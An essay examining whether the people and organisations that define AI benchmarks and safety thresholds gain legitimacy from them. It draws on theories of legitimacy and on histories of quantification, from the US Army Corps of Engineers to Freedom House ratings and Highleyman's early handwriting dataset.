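# Whether AI capability and safety metrics give legitimacy to those who define them

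## What legitimacy is and what the claim says

AI companies usually publish test scores when they release a new model. When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it advertised the model's performance on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. A company called Epoch AI had hired mathematicians to write the problems, with OpenAI's money (Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). The score let OpenAI tell the public that its model did well on a difficult outside test. Epoch AI's gain is less clear. It may have gained only publicity. But the journalists, investors and officials who repeated the score may also have come to see Epoch AI as the body that decides how good AI is at mathematics, and would turn to it next time without asking why they should.

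Some recent writing on AI comes close to assuming that outcome. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) attributes the power of a test's maker to decisions about which capabilities to measure, how much weight to give each one, how hard to make the test, and when to retire it. Those decisions shape what investors, regulators and the public believe about AI progress. But an organization can shape beliefs without anyone thinking it has a right to. The stronger claim about legitimacy is that people come to regard the maker of a metric as entitled to judge because of the metric.

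### Metrics, benchmarks and thresholds

A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system or an organisation into a number, a grade or a level. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Testers usually mark a model's answers against an answer key, and the total score often goes into a public ranking called a leaderboard. A safety threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator says stricter duties apply. For instance, a developer might promise to guard a model more closely once tests show that it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The definer of a metric is the person or body that chooses what it measures, how to score results, and when to change or withdraw the metric.

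People can disagree about what a test of "reasoning" or "safety" measures, because no one can observe either directly. Psychologists call such a trait a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a metric captures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) breaks the idea into several checks. For a test of mathematical ability, one would check, roughly, whether the questions look like mathematics and whether they cover all the important parts of it, not only those that are easy to mark. One would also check whether high scorers go on to do well at mathematical work outside the test, and whether the scores track those on other mathematics tests but not those on tests of other abilities.

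Some benchmarks fail the last check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank the same models. One accuracy score, from a test called BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings matched those of reasoning tests more closely than those of other bias tests, so it may be measuring reasoning. Branford and Kraft cite Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that more than half used a contested definition of the concept being measured or no definition. Slightly under half came with no reported argument or evidence for their validity.

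A metric can also start out valid and later stop being so. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary targets in 1975. Branford and Kraft mention the suspicion that developers target SWE-Bench, a programming test, by choosing training examples that closely resemble those in the test. The more people rely on a benchmark, the more reason developers have to aim at it, and the sooner its score stops measuring what people relied on it to measure. The definer then has to revise or replace the test and hope that everyone accepts the new one.

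### Being believed and being entitled

"Legitimate" has two meanings, and arguments about AI testing often switch between them. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A benchmark maker does not rule anyone, so for AI metrics the relevant right is a weaker entitlement to judge. A body has perceived legitimacy if those affected believe it is entitled to judge or decide, and normative legitimacy if it is in fact entitled, whatever people believe.

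The perceived sense of legitimacy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief that lends prestige to the people in charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber named three sources of that belief: long tradition, faith in a particular leader, and trust in the legality of the rules. He used the concept to explain why an order that people believe in is more stable than one they obey out of habit or self-interest.

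Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if legitimacy were only belief, a good enough publicity campaign could make any power legitimate, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of poor public relations. For Beetham, power is legitimate to the extent that one can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, whether or not they have drawn that conclusion themselves. His example was British elections, in which the voting rules had begun to produce parliaments that matched the votes cast less and less well, in a society that believed in representation. The system was losing legitimacy before the public noticed, and without anyone changing their beliefs. He set out three conditions for legitimacy: power follows established rules, beliefs shared by the powerful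 and their subordinates justify those rules, and the subordinates do something that expresses consent.

Beetham's objection to Weber also applies to AI, though he was not writing about it. Suppose everyone trusts a leaderboard and believes its owner should not secretly take money from the companies it ranks, but the owner does so anyway. By Weber's definition, the owner is legitimate until people find out, whereas by Beetham's, the owner's legitimacy was flawed from the day of the payment.

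Neither account offers a standard, other than the society's own, for judging whether a body deserves its standing. Buchanan and Keohane tried to supply one for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. Such a body should not persist in serious injustice, should deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better, and should follow its own stated procedures and goals. In their view, the more of these criteria an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Because outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets them, Buchanan and Keohane also require it to give critics the information they need, including critics who want to change how it is held accountable. An institution that persistently refuses is presumed illegitimate.

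The most useful parts of Buchanan and Keohane's standard for AI metrics are whether an institution follows its stated procedures and whether it is open to revision. One can ask whether any benchmark maker followed its own rules, disclosed its funders and corrected its errors. Other parts are hard to apply to benchmarks. Buchanan and Keohane normally expect the continuing consent of democratic states, but benchmark makers don't seek that consent before publishing.

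### Three kinds, and some near neighbours

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of organisational legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a small AI company supports a leaderboard on which it does well. Moral legitimacy rests on people's belief that the organisation is doing the right thing, perhaps because it publishes its mistakes. Cognitive legitimacy rests on familiarity, as when a reporter quotes a certain score because it is the usual one and any other would need explaining. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) illustrates cognitive legitimacy with an old office saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM.

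If backing a leaderboard out of self-interest counts as granting it pragmatic legitimacy, then nearly every popular benchmark has made its definer legitimate, and the claim leaves little to investigate. Buchanan and Keohane would not count such backing, since they hold that a right to rule cannot be reduced to anyone's advantage. Their sharper test is whether people have a content-independent reason to go along with an authority, meaning a reason that holds whatever they think of the particular ruling. A company that publishes a bad score without disputing the definer's right to give it may have such a reason, but a company that quotes a benchmark when it wins and attacks it when it loses does not.

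The same test helps to tell legitimacy from things that resemble it. Power is the easiest to separate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private companies that set rules for speech and access on a huge scale, often outside the channels that the public recognises as conferring authority. Popularity is harder to separate, but Deephouse and colleagues, Suchman among them, treat reputation as being liked or favoured, status as rank, and legitimacy as being appropriate. They recommend dropping the word "desirable" from Suchman's earlier definition because it blurred the difference.

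Expertise is harder to distinguish from authority. An expert gives people evidence to weigh along with everything else they know, while an authority, in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account, gives them an instruction that replaces some of that weighing. A teacher who sets homework, for example, expects her students to treat her instruction as sufficient reason to do it. Raz thought authority was justified, roughly, when people act on their own reasons better by following it than by working things out for themselves. A hospital that cannot test AI systems might be right to follow a sound benchmark on those grounds. But a person can accept that Epoch AI's mathematicians have far more expertise and still deny that Epoch AI should decide what score counts as "expert".

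People can also use a standard without treating it as legitimate. Drivers keep to one side of the road because other drivers do, and Buchanan and Keohane note that this raises no question of legitimacy. Much reporting of benchmark scores may be similar, since companies report the tests their rivals report so that buyers can compare.

### The claim in five steps

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

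1. Defining a metric requires choices that reasonable people could dispute.
2. The number makes those choices look impartial.
3. Audiences defer to the number, accepting it without checking it themselves.
4. Their deference passes to the definer.
5. It amounts to accepting the definer's right to judge, beyond finding the number useful.

The best-supported part of the claim is that the choices are disputable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists some of them: which capability to target, how to turn it into tasks, how to adapt questions for machines, and how to score the answers. Definers also choose what to leave out. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks, sorted by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned models' tendency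 to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliability. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. If separate teams designed tests of the same concept and arrived at much the same test and ranking, that would refute this step for that metric. This might happen for a narrow skill, but it is hard to imagine for "safety".

The evidence that numbers hide these choices is thinner. The historian Theodore Porter argued that officials use numbers to look impartial, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review from several disciplines, warns that tests of contested ideas such as fairness create a false sense of certainty. The review also reports objections to using posts from a Reddit forum, where strangers judge each other's quarrels, as a stand-in for ethics. Those objections point to a questionable choice behind a number, but they also show that some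 readers noticed it. If ordinary readers notice such choices too, or if they find a written verdict as impartial as a score, this step of the argument fails.

Deference is easy to overstate, because people may quote a score without believing it, as a company's marketing department might. Better evidence of deference is that people use a metric to settle a question rather than judging it themselves. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for offensive output that relies on an automated scoring tool, Perspective API. Developers treat the tool as the accepted standard for toxicity despite its known biases. Evidence that buyers and regulators routinely rerun the tests, or set the scores aside when they decide, would count against the claim that they defer to metrics.

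A metric does not always give standing to whoever defined it. In the early days of the motor industry, endurance contests built legitimacy for the winning cars and for the industry as a whole, according to research by Rao that Deephouse and colleagues summarise. They mention no such gain for the organisers. Branford and Kraft list praise, citations and public trust among the rewards of AI benchmarks, and these likewise go to the laboratories that score highest. If people who rely on a benchmark cannot name its maker, or give the maker's next test no more weight than a stranger's, then they are deferring to the scores and not to the maker.

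We can tell whether people accept a definer's right to judge only when the definer does something they dislike. It might change the scoring so that a leading model drops, or rule on a question that the old metric never covered. If users leave at once, they had only found the metric useful and had not accepted the definer's right to judge. Changed behaviour alone is weak evidence of acceptance, because organisations often chase measures they resent, as law schools have done with rankings.

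### The reverse direction

The main rival explanation is that people trust a metric because they already trust the respected body that made it. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Branford and Kraft cite a study by Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, which found that elite Western institutions had made most of the popular question-answering benchmarks it examined. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier work by Raji and colleagues to argue that institutional legitimacy, along with access to models and legal protection, affects who can carry out consequential assessments. On that view, evaluators need legitimacy before they can carry out such assessments, so their legitimacy cannot originate in the metric.

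Organisation researchers call part of the mechanism "legitimacy spillover". Haack and colleagues, whose work Deephouse and colleagues review, argued that when people know little about a body, such as the United Nations Global Compact (a scheme for responsible business), they judge it by their feelings about the organisations affiliated with it. A new benchmark with a famous university's name on it could gain legitimacy in the same way.

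The two directions are hard to tell apart because they tend to happen together. A new organisation often launches with its first metric, so press coverage of one also covers the other. Its founders bring reputations from earlier jobs, and funders may pay in advance because they expect the metric to matter. The two directions can also form a loop, in which an existing reputation gets the first metric noticed, the metric brings invitations, and the organisation has a stronger reputation when it releases the next one.

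The most informative cases are therefore those in which a team's standing and the adoption of its metric differ. If everyone adopts an obscure team's metric and officials later consult the team on other matters, that is good evidence for the claim. A famous institution whose metric nobody uses counts against the idea that standing is enough to get a metric adopted. But many benchmarks from obscure teams go unused, and a history that covers only the successful ones will make metrics look like a more reliable route to authority than they are.

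### What counts as evidence

Beetham advised against asking people whether they think a power is legitimate, because even scholars struggle with the word. He thought public rules, justifications and acts that express consent were better evidence. This advice suits his own definition of legitimacy, but perceived legitimacy is a belief, so surveys are still useful for studying it if their questions are concrete. Asking a developer "would you accept this score if it put your model last?" is likely to reveal more than asking whether the scorer is legitimate. Deephouse and colleagues note that general surveys about the legitimacy of specific organisations are fairly rare.

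Citing a metric in law is a very public act, but legislators may choose a measure because it is convenient. A law can also require measurement without favouring anyone who defines the metrics. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. That requirement gives standing to a particular benchmark maker only if someone with authority also says whose benchmark counts.

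Funding shows that somebody values the work, but perhaps only because they want the results. It can also come before the metric, in which case the metric cannot have caused it. Invitations to advise governments are better evidence of legitimacy, especially when the subject lies outside what the metric measures. But governments also invite experts who have never published a metric, so it matters when the first invitation came and what else the expert was known for.

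Silence about an organisation is the hardest response to interpret, because from outside, taking it for granted looks just like indifference. Deephouse and colleagues observe that most people take most organisations for granted most of the time. They draw on a model by Tost in which people keep a passive judgement until a shock makes them reconsider. A public challenge to a metric is such a shock. Before the challenge, a thousand citations may mean only that the metric was convenient. Afterwards, each user has to decide whether to defend whoever defined the metric, demand changes or stop using it.

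## Theories of how numbers give authority

Historians and sociologists studied the authority of numbers long before anyone ranked AI models. Most wrote about governments and subjects such as dams, censuses and foreign aid. They broadly agree that people can accept a judgement expressed as a number when they would not accept it from a person. They disagree about who gains from this, and in one influential account officials turn to numbers because their own position is weak.

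### Porter and the Army engineers

Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that members of a close-knit group, such as an established scientific field, can settle most disagreements through skill, judgement and shared habits, while outsiders who distrust the group want explicit rules. Porter defines an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest, so by his definition, a profession that has to calculate by rule has failed to become an elite.

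His simplest example is income tax. If a government asked everyone to pay a fair share, people would plead hardship. Experts might set each person's bill better than the rules do, but taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So tax codes are long and rigid, even though nobody has found a formula for dividing the burden justly.

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences and waterways. Early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, according to the summary of *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*. The Corps therefore had little need for standard methods. In 1927 Congress told it to study every major river basin in the country. The Corps then used some estimates of costs and benefits to discipline its growing programme,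 according to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). Under the Flood Control Act of 1936, which the report quotes, the government should take part in a flood-control project if the benefits "to whomsoever they accrue" exceed the estimated costs. The Corps now had to find a ratio of benefits to costs above one before Congress could authorise construction.

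The law changed little at first. Members of the congressional committees that oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and had no reason to probe the arithmetic. But Congress was also spending far more on water, which attracted stronger opponents. Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism, and railways thought the government should not be building canals. Both sent representatives to the hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it had drawn its samples, forecast freight and chosen interest rates. The electricity companies complained that it had ignored how demand for power varies over the day. The opponents won few of these disputes, but they made it much harder for the Corps to answer that its engineers knew best.

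Other agencies caused the Corps more trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on whether the dam would bring greater benefits for flood control, which was the Corps's business, or irrigation, which was the Bureau's. The agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To prevent more of these fights, the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts oversaw a move to uniform methods, which academic economists increasingly helped to apply.

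On Porter's account, a body under suspicion publishes a metric to show that it is not acting arbitrarily. When opponents challenge the metric, the body has to explain more of its method. Other parties then take part in revising the metric, and the body ends up with less discretion than it had before anyone asked for numbers. But the Corps kept its role, and the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* describes the Corps's analyses as still central to decisions about federal water projects.

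The case does not fit the idea that metrics create authority well, because the Corps already had authority and used numbers to defend it once others had begun to attack it. Porter also does not show that the railways came to accept the Corps's right to decide. The benefit-cost rule gave them a better way to fight the Corps. Alexander Campolo has nevertheless applied Porter's argument to the US defence agency's common tests for speech and language systems.

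### How unlike things come to share a scale

Porter explains why officials adopt numbers. In a 1998 article, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens asked what happens to the things that officials count. They studied commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one scale so that people can compare them, as prices and school grades do. Once two qualities share a scale, people can trade one against the other, and a dispute about what matters starts to look like an arithmetic problem.

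Suppose a laboratory tests two imaginary AI models on reasoning and on refusing dangerous requests, and marks each test out of 100.

| | Reasoning | Refusing dangerous requests | Total if reasoning counts for 70% | Total if reasoning counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 81 | 69 |
| Model B | 70 | 85 | 74.5 | 80.5 |

Model A wins under the first weighting and Model B under the second, although neither model has changed. The order flips when reasoning counts for about 56% of the total. Further testing could not show whether the right weight is 50% or 60%, because that depends on how much reasoning ability one would give up for a safer model. A reader who sees only "81" and "74.5" cannot tell that someone chose the weights. If Model B's developer objects to them, the objection sounds like resentment over losing.

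Espeland and Stevens argue that a scale has the most power when people no longer notice that it required a decision. Their account suggests that some challenges help the definer, because a critic who asks for different weights accepts that one scale can rank the models and leaves the definer in charge of it. Refusing the scale is more threatening. Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) describes such a refusal in Arizona, where the proposed Orme Dam would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to a Yavapai community. Many residents would not discuss what their land was worth, since naming any price would have meant agreeing that enough money could replace it.

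Changing a ranking's weights is awkward for whoever set them, because the order can change without any new data, which reminds everyone that somebody chose the old weights. The ranked organisations may also have spent years adapting to those weights. Espeland later studied this effect, called reactivity, in American law schools with Michael Sauder.

The French statistician Alain Desrosières drew a similar conclusion from the history of official statistics, arguing that people must agree on what to count before they can measure it. Before a government can count the unemployed, someone has to decide whether a student looking for weekend work is one of them. Officials write the decision into questionnaires, laws and training manuals. After some years the public treats the unemployment rate as a fact about the country, like its rainfall. A category still has real effects when benefits, budgets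 and elections depend on it, and people can argue about it only because they share it, so Desrosières did not conclude that the rate was a fiction.

Some conventions never settle in this way. In *the greatest number*, an interview for the magazine *Triple Canopy*, Florin and Porter discuss a series of tables that the French inspector-general of asylums published in 1867 to standardise medical statistics. Asylum doctors insisted that their institutions were distinctive and needed their own categories. The war with Prussia ended the effort in 1870, before anyone could get into the habit of using the tables.

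If Desrosières is right, a metric's definer gains much more authority from years of its use than from publishing it. Critics who say a statistical office has miscounted pose little danger to it, since they agree that there is something to count. Critics of the category itself face a harder task because so much else depends on it. Changing the definition is also risky for the office, because when a rate jumps overnight, people remember that it rests on an agreement.

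His account also raises a difficulty for the claim that people who defer to a number will defer to whoever defined it. Once a convention is accepted as fact, it no longer needs an author, and few people who quote the unemployment rate could say who defined it. Porter's remarks on the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, suggest that a definer can benefit without getting any credit. Scientists argued fiercely over the unit in the late nineteenth century, and the British effectively won. The result helped British electrical manufacturers, but British scientists did not describe it as a victory for their local standard.

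Kevin Davis, Benedict Kingsbury and Sally Engle Merry extended the argument to international affairs in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (2012), which examined rankings of countries on matters such as corruption or human rights. They defined an indicator as a named set of simplified data that ranks countries or organisations by performance. They called it a technology of governance because it can do some of what a law does. It sets a standard, sorts countries by how well they meet it, and gives governments a reason to improve. It also contains a theory of what a good country is like, usually found in the technical notes.

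A government may change a law to rise in a ranking it considers worthless, because investors read the ranking. Davis, Kingsbury and Merry would therefore expect a definer to gain influence soon after publication if donors or investors act on the ranking. Challenges to the ranking then tend to become arguments among specialists, which exclude most of the people affected. The definer can also revise the standard without the hearings or votes that would precede a change in the law.

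### The critical theorists

Another tradition is more hostile to measurement. Porter recalls that the German philosopher Theodor Adorno worked on studies of radio after emigrating to America. When his colleagues asked him to measure culture, he reflected that culture might be precisely the condition that excludes a mind capable of measuring it.

In a 1968 essay, *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, Jürgen Habermas distinguished technical questions, about the best means to a given end, from practical ones, about which ends to pursue and how to live together. He argued that experts can answer technical questions, but that practical ones require discussion among citizens. He thought that modern governments increasingly presented practical questions as technical ones, which left citizens with nothing to discuss and let governments claim support for competent management. In AI, the practical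 question of how much danger a company may impose on the public would become the technical question of whether a model scored below a threshold. Whoever set the threshold would gain authority, because people would argue about the score instead of the acceptable level of danger. The definer would respond to any objection by offering a more accurate test. Habermas would not regard this authority as justified, because he thought that justification required reasons that those affected could accept in open debate.

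Lohmann's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1997) describes the Corps's favourite tool in very similar terms, as something that can turn political conflict into quiet office work. But Lohmann adds that the closer officials get to pure calculation, the more unforeseen political difficulties they meet. The Corps's experience supports both claims. Its numbers attracted a fight, which one would not expect from Habermas's theory. But the electricity companies, which objected to public power as such, spent much of that fight disputing benefit estimates.

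Herbert Marcuse was more worried about what measurement does to concepts. *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) criticizes operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it, so that "length" means whatever one gets by using a ruler. Marcuse thought this doctrine did great harm in the study of society. One of his examples was research on workers' complaints at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant. Some workers complained that wages were too low. The researchers found this too vague to use and restated it as a fact about one man, whose wife was ill and whose pay did not cover his bills. Management could check the new statement and perhaps help him, but the complaint about what workers in general earned was lost.

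On Marcuse's account, if "safe" came to mean "passes the safety benchmark", nobody could say that a model had passed and was still unsafe. Whoever defined the benchmark could not be wrong about safety, and could change what safety is by revising the test. This is the most extreme prediction in the literature, and people falsify it whenever they complain that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* made that complaint about the bias score that tracked reasoning. Marcuse may still be right about settings where only the score is passed on, such as a procurement form with a box for it.

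Michel Foucault was more interested in how institutions examine people than in whether people believe in authority. He thought political theory spent too long on the sovereign's right to rule. *Discipline and Punish* (1975) describes how schools, hospitals and armies watch each person, compare them with a norm and write the result in a file. Pupils learn to see themselves as good or bad at arithmetic, and begin to correct themselves. On this view, a published benchmark already has power over developers when they use it to judge their own progress, even if they have never thought about its maker. A critic who responds with a better test extends the system of examination, and the people who define the tests will soon be examined too.

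Porter calls the culture of objectivity "a kind of Foucaultian world". In his account of mental testing in American schools, the tests gave power to the administrators who used them. Standardised scores helped principals assert authority over teachers and eased the suspicions of parents who thought their child deserved promotion.

Pierre Bourdieu's theory best fits the rival explanation, that people trust a metric because they already trust its maker. Bourdieu used the term symbolic capital for wealth, education or social position that other people recognise as merit. They see competence and overlook the advantages behind it. *Social Space and Symbolic Power* (1989) describes this capital as a kind of credit that people win in earlier struggles and can use to impose their own categories on others. People could therefore receive two identical benchmarks very differently, depending on their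 makers' credit. A dispute over the scoring would also be a dispute over who is entitled to measure, and a definer could revise its metric safely as long as its credit lasted.

Porter agrees with these critics that officials introduced cost-benefit methods partly to contain or bypass public debate, but he denies that the methods produced a new anti-democratic elite. He argues that people allow economists to work close to power on the assumption that they are only following rules, and that showing they have been creative is a damning criticism. He calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". He adds that, until recently, quantifiers were generally weaker than their opponents. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play wrote in 1885 that a country with a hereditary aristocracy did not really need statistics, because its rulers had learned to govern from childhood.

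Self-denial can also bring authority. Karl Pearson, the founder of modern mathematical statistics, taught that scientists should eliminate themselves from their judgements. Porter observes that this doctrine tended to raise the standing of men like Pearson, who could now speak for science instead of for themselves. This is probably the best explanation in Porter's work of how a weak group could gain authority through a metric, but it depends on the group appearing not to want authority.

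Porter and Bourdieu disagree most sharply. Bourdieu holds that those with the most standing impose their measures on everyone else, while Porter holds that they can do without measures. Both could be partly right about AI. Groups that lack standing may have the most reason to publish strict, rule-bound tests, while the tests that spread come mainly from groups that already had standing.

### The strong thesis about AI

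*Constructing Capabilities* (Grill, 2024) applies several of these ideas to AI. It treats a model's "capabilities" as contested constructions that depend on who tests the model, with what, and for which audience. Testers want to understand the systems, but Grill argues that their tests are also performances meant to convince people, and that the tests win attention, investment and scientific legitimacy.

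In such a performance, a company quotes its score on an academic benchmark, which gives its claim an air of scientific authority. The single percentage hides many judgements. If data workers disagreed about the right answer to a question, for example, the benchmark treats the majority's answer as correct. When outsiders cannot check a claim, they have to decide whom to trust. Grill's example is a preprint in which Microsoft researchers described an OpenAI model as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Critics pointed out that the data needed to verify this independently were not available. A failed performance can be expensive. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its Bard chatbot made an error in a product demonstration.

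In Grill's account, most of the benefit goes to companies that did not define the benchmark. Academics often have design authority, which is control over what an evaluation tests and how it is scored, and they can turn it into publications, careers and grants. Large AI companies have infrastructure authority, which is control over the models, computing power, data and money that the evaluation depends on. Grill sees a conflict of interest in this, because those who profit from the technology also control the means of producing knowledge about it. Grill expects that if scores stagnate, trust in current leaderboards will decline and larger initiatives with new standards will follow. These might restore confidence in testing without benefiting the people who made the old tests.

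*The Benchmark Ceiling* puts more of the power with whoever designs and maintains the benchmark. It supports the argument with a formal model, in which a system's score is

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Bias is any systematic gap between a model's score and its quality, such as the gap caused by test questions leaking into training data. Validity is how well the benchmark distinguishes the best models from one another. If validity falls by half, the variance of the noise term quadruples. Validity falls as models improve, because every leading model now answers the easy questions and only questions near the limit of current ability separate them. The definer must therefore keep revising the benchmark, at a rising cost, because writing such questions takes rare experts.

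As more money and regulation come to depend on scores, companies gain more from steering a benchmark towards their strengths. The model also shows how they could do this without changing the weights. In the imaginary ranking above, Model A's developer could persuade the laboratory to add a second reasoning test. As a remedy, the paper proposes keeping the live questions secret and publishing the procedures, including who governs the benchmark, how experts are selected and when old questions are retired.

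This is a persuasive account of opportunity and motive, but neither work shows that audiences come to accept anyone's right to judge. The formal model does not include the public's opinion of the definer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* uses wage data from micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. People doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter. The gap suggests that good question writers are scarce, but it does not measure deference. Grill relies on company announcements, news reports, social media and earlier research, which are better evidence of what companies wanted people to believe than of what people believed.

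### Do metrics bind their makers?

An obvious reply to the strong thesis, based on Porter's work, is that a metric limits whoever publishes it. In the interview, Porter says experts often disliked the "straitjacket of inflexible rules" but felt they had no choice. Florin suggests that professionals who uphold such systems risk weakening their own authority. Porter answers that there is power in being allowed to depart from the rules, and that accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to do so.

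The history of American accounting shows the limits of this reply. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants argued that figures mislead without interpretation and that the public should rely on professional judgement. Government regulators wanted standard categories, and largely got them. The profession then set up its own standards board so that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, would not dictate everything. Individual accountants lost discretion, but the board still helped write the rules. A metric mostly binds those who apply it, and those who define it may have more freedom, depending on who can stop them from changing it.

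Congress, rival agencies and the courts could all put pressure on the Corps. The maker of a voluntary AI benchmark usually faces no comparable pressure, and can change the scoring, drop a category or retire the test at the risk of embarrassment. Still, announcing a rule in advance gives critics a standard to hold the maker to, as Beetham's and Buchanan and Keohane's standards both require. It can also make it harder for an honest definer to voice a concern. Suppose an evaluator has said that a model is dangerous only above a certain score, and then becomes alarmed by a model that scores below it. The evaluator can follow its own rule and stay quiet, or speak up and admit that the rule was inadequate. The strong thesis should therefore be amended to say that a metric may give its definer more authority to report a result while reducing its freedom to say anything else.

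### Raters and their audiences

The political scientist Sarah Bush has raised a different objection, based on the history of an older metric, the Freedom House ratings. Freedom House, an American organisation, labels each country free, partly free or not free according to its political rights and civil liberties. Scholars have criticised its methods for decades. In the early years Raymond Gastil produced most of the ratings himself, and Freedom House has received much of its money from the US government. Yet journalists and officials often quote the ratings, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, uses them in deciding which countries qualify for its grants.

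In *The Politics of Rating Freedom* (2017), Bush argued that Freedom House's ratings owe much of their authority to ideological affinity. They carry weight with people who already share Freedom House's idea of freedom, many of them in American foreign policy, and much less with others. If so, the ratings gave people who already agreed with Freedom House something convenient to cite, rather than persuading them that it was entitled to judge.

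Grill describes AI safety groups that ask experts to forecast when models will reach certain benchmark scores, and treat scores reached earlier than forecast as evidence of urgent danger. Critics reply that this work distracts from the harm AI products already do. People who worry about catastrophe and people who think that worry is a distraction could read the same report on a test for dangerous AI and disagree about whether the test's maker is an authority or a campaigner.

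If Freedom House's authority rests on affinity with its users, as Bush's explanation holds, it should lose little when a government it rates "not free" calls the ratings propaganda, because its main users never trusted that government. Criticism from those users would be much more serious, and so would a revision that moved the ratings away from their idea of freedom. The best evidence against Bush's explanation would be people who accept a definer's verdicts despite disliking its outlook.

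Even so, affinity cannot account for all of a rater's influence. Once an aid agency has written Freedom House's scores into its rules, a government that wants aid has to care about them, whatever it thinks of Freedom House. The importance of affinity probably also depends on what is being measured. Freedom House's analysts have to judge how free a country is, and readers with other politics can reasonably disagree. A mathematics benchmark has an answer key that even a hostile mathematician can check. Shared outlook should therefore matter less for tests of mathematics than for ratings of safety, where the definer has to decide what counts as harm.

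## The US defence agency's common tests for speech and language systems

Tests of handwriting and speech recognition have answer keys, as mathematics tests do. Someone wrote a particular letter or read out a particular sentence, and a machine either recognises it or doesn't. Yet researchers in both fields spent years reporting results that nobody else could easily check. In speech recognition this changed after 1986, when a US defence agency that was funding the research also began to test it. The researchers disliked the tests at first, but they were soon testing themselves far more often than the agency did.

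### A temporary standard

In the late 1950s several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwritten characters. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which method was best. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, designed a scanner to help. They asked 50 people to write the capital letters and the ten digits. They stored each of the 1,800 characters on punch cards as a 12-by-12 grid of black and white squares.

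Highleyman and Kamentsky then reproduced a rival method and ran it on their own data. Its inventors, Bledsoe and Browning, had reported that it recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. On Highleyman and Kamentsky's data, it recognised 19.6%, according to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024). Guessing at random would have scored about 3%.

Bledsoe thought the new figure was too low and asked for the data. According to Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Highleyman posted the punch cards to Sandia Labs, where Bledsoe trained his system on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten. This may have been the first time anyone split a dataset this way. After adjusting the settings, he got about 40% right, twice the Bell Labs figure but only half his original 78.4%. He objected that the dataset was too small and said good performance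 might take a thousand alphabets instead of fifty. The shared data had shown that his original result did not hold for other people's handwriting, but the two sides still disagreed about how good the method was.

In 1963 Highleyman offered a copy of his data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, and called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". He wrote that a formal standard ought to be better thought out and more complete. Orr and Kang argue that researchers came to accept scores on his data as the measure of a method anyway, because it was early and easy to get. The group of researchers who used it can't have been large, though, since Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies may ever have existed.

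In *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, Munson, Duda and Hart (1968) reported that general statistical methods still misread between 42% and 60% of Highleyman's characters, while their own method misread 32%. They suggested using the human error rate on the same characters as the standard, which would have given laboratories a goal other than outperforming one another.

Highleyman gained very little. By 1963 he had left both his research post and the field. In a thread that gwern reposted, Recht wrote that Highleyman considered the project a failure and that almost nobody Recht had spoken to had heard of him. The case is a weak test of whether a metric brings authority, because Highleyman did not stay to use any authority he might have gained. Still, people compared their methods on his data for years, and no one has shown that they treated him as a judge of the field.

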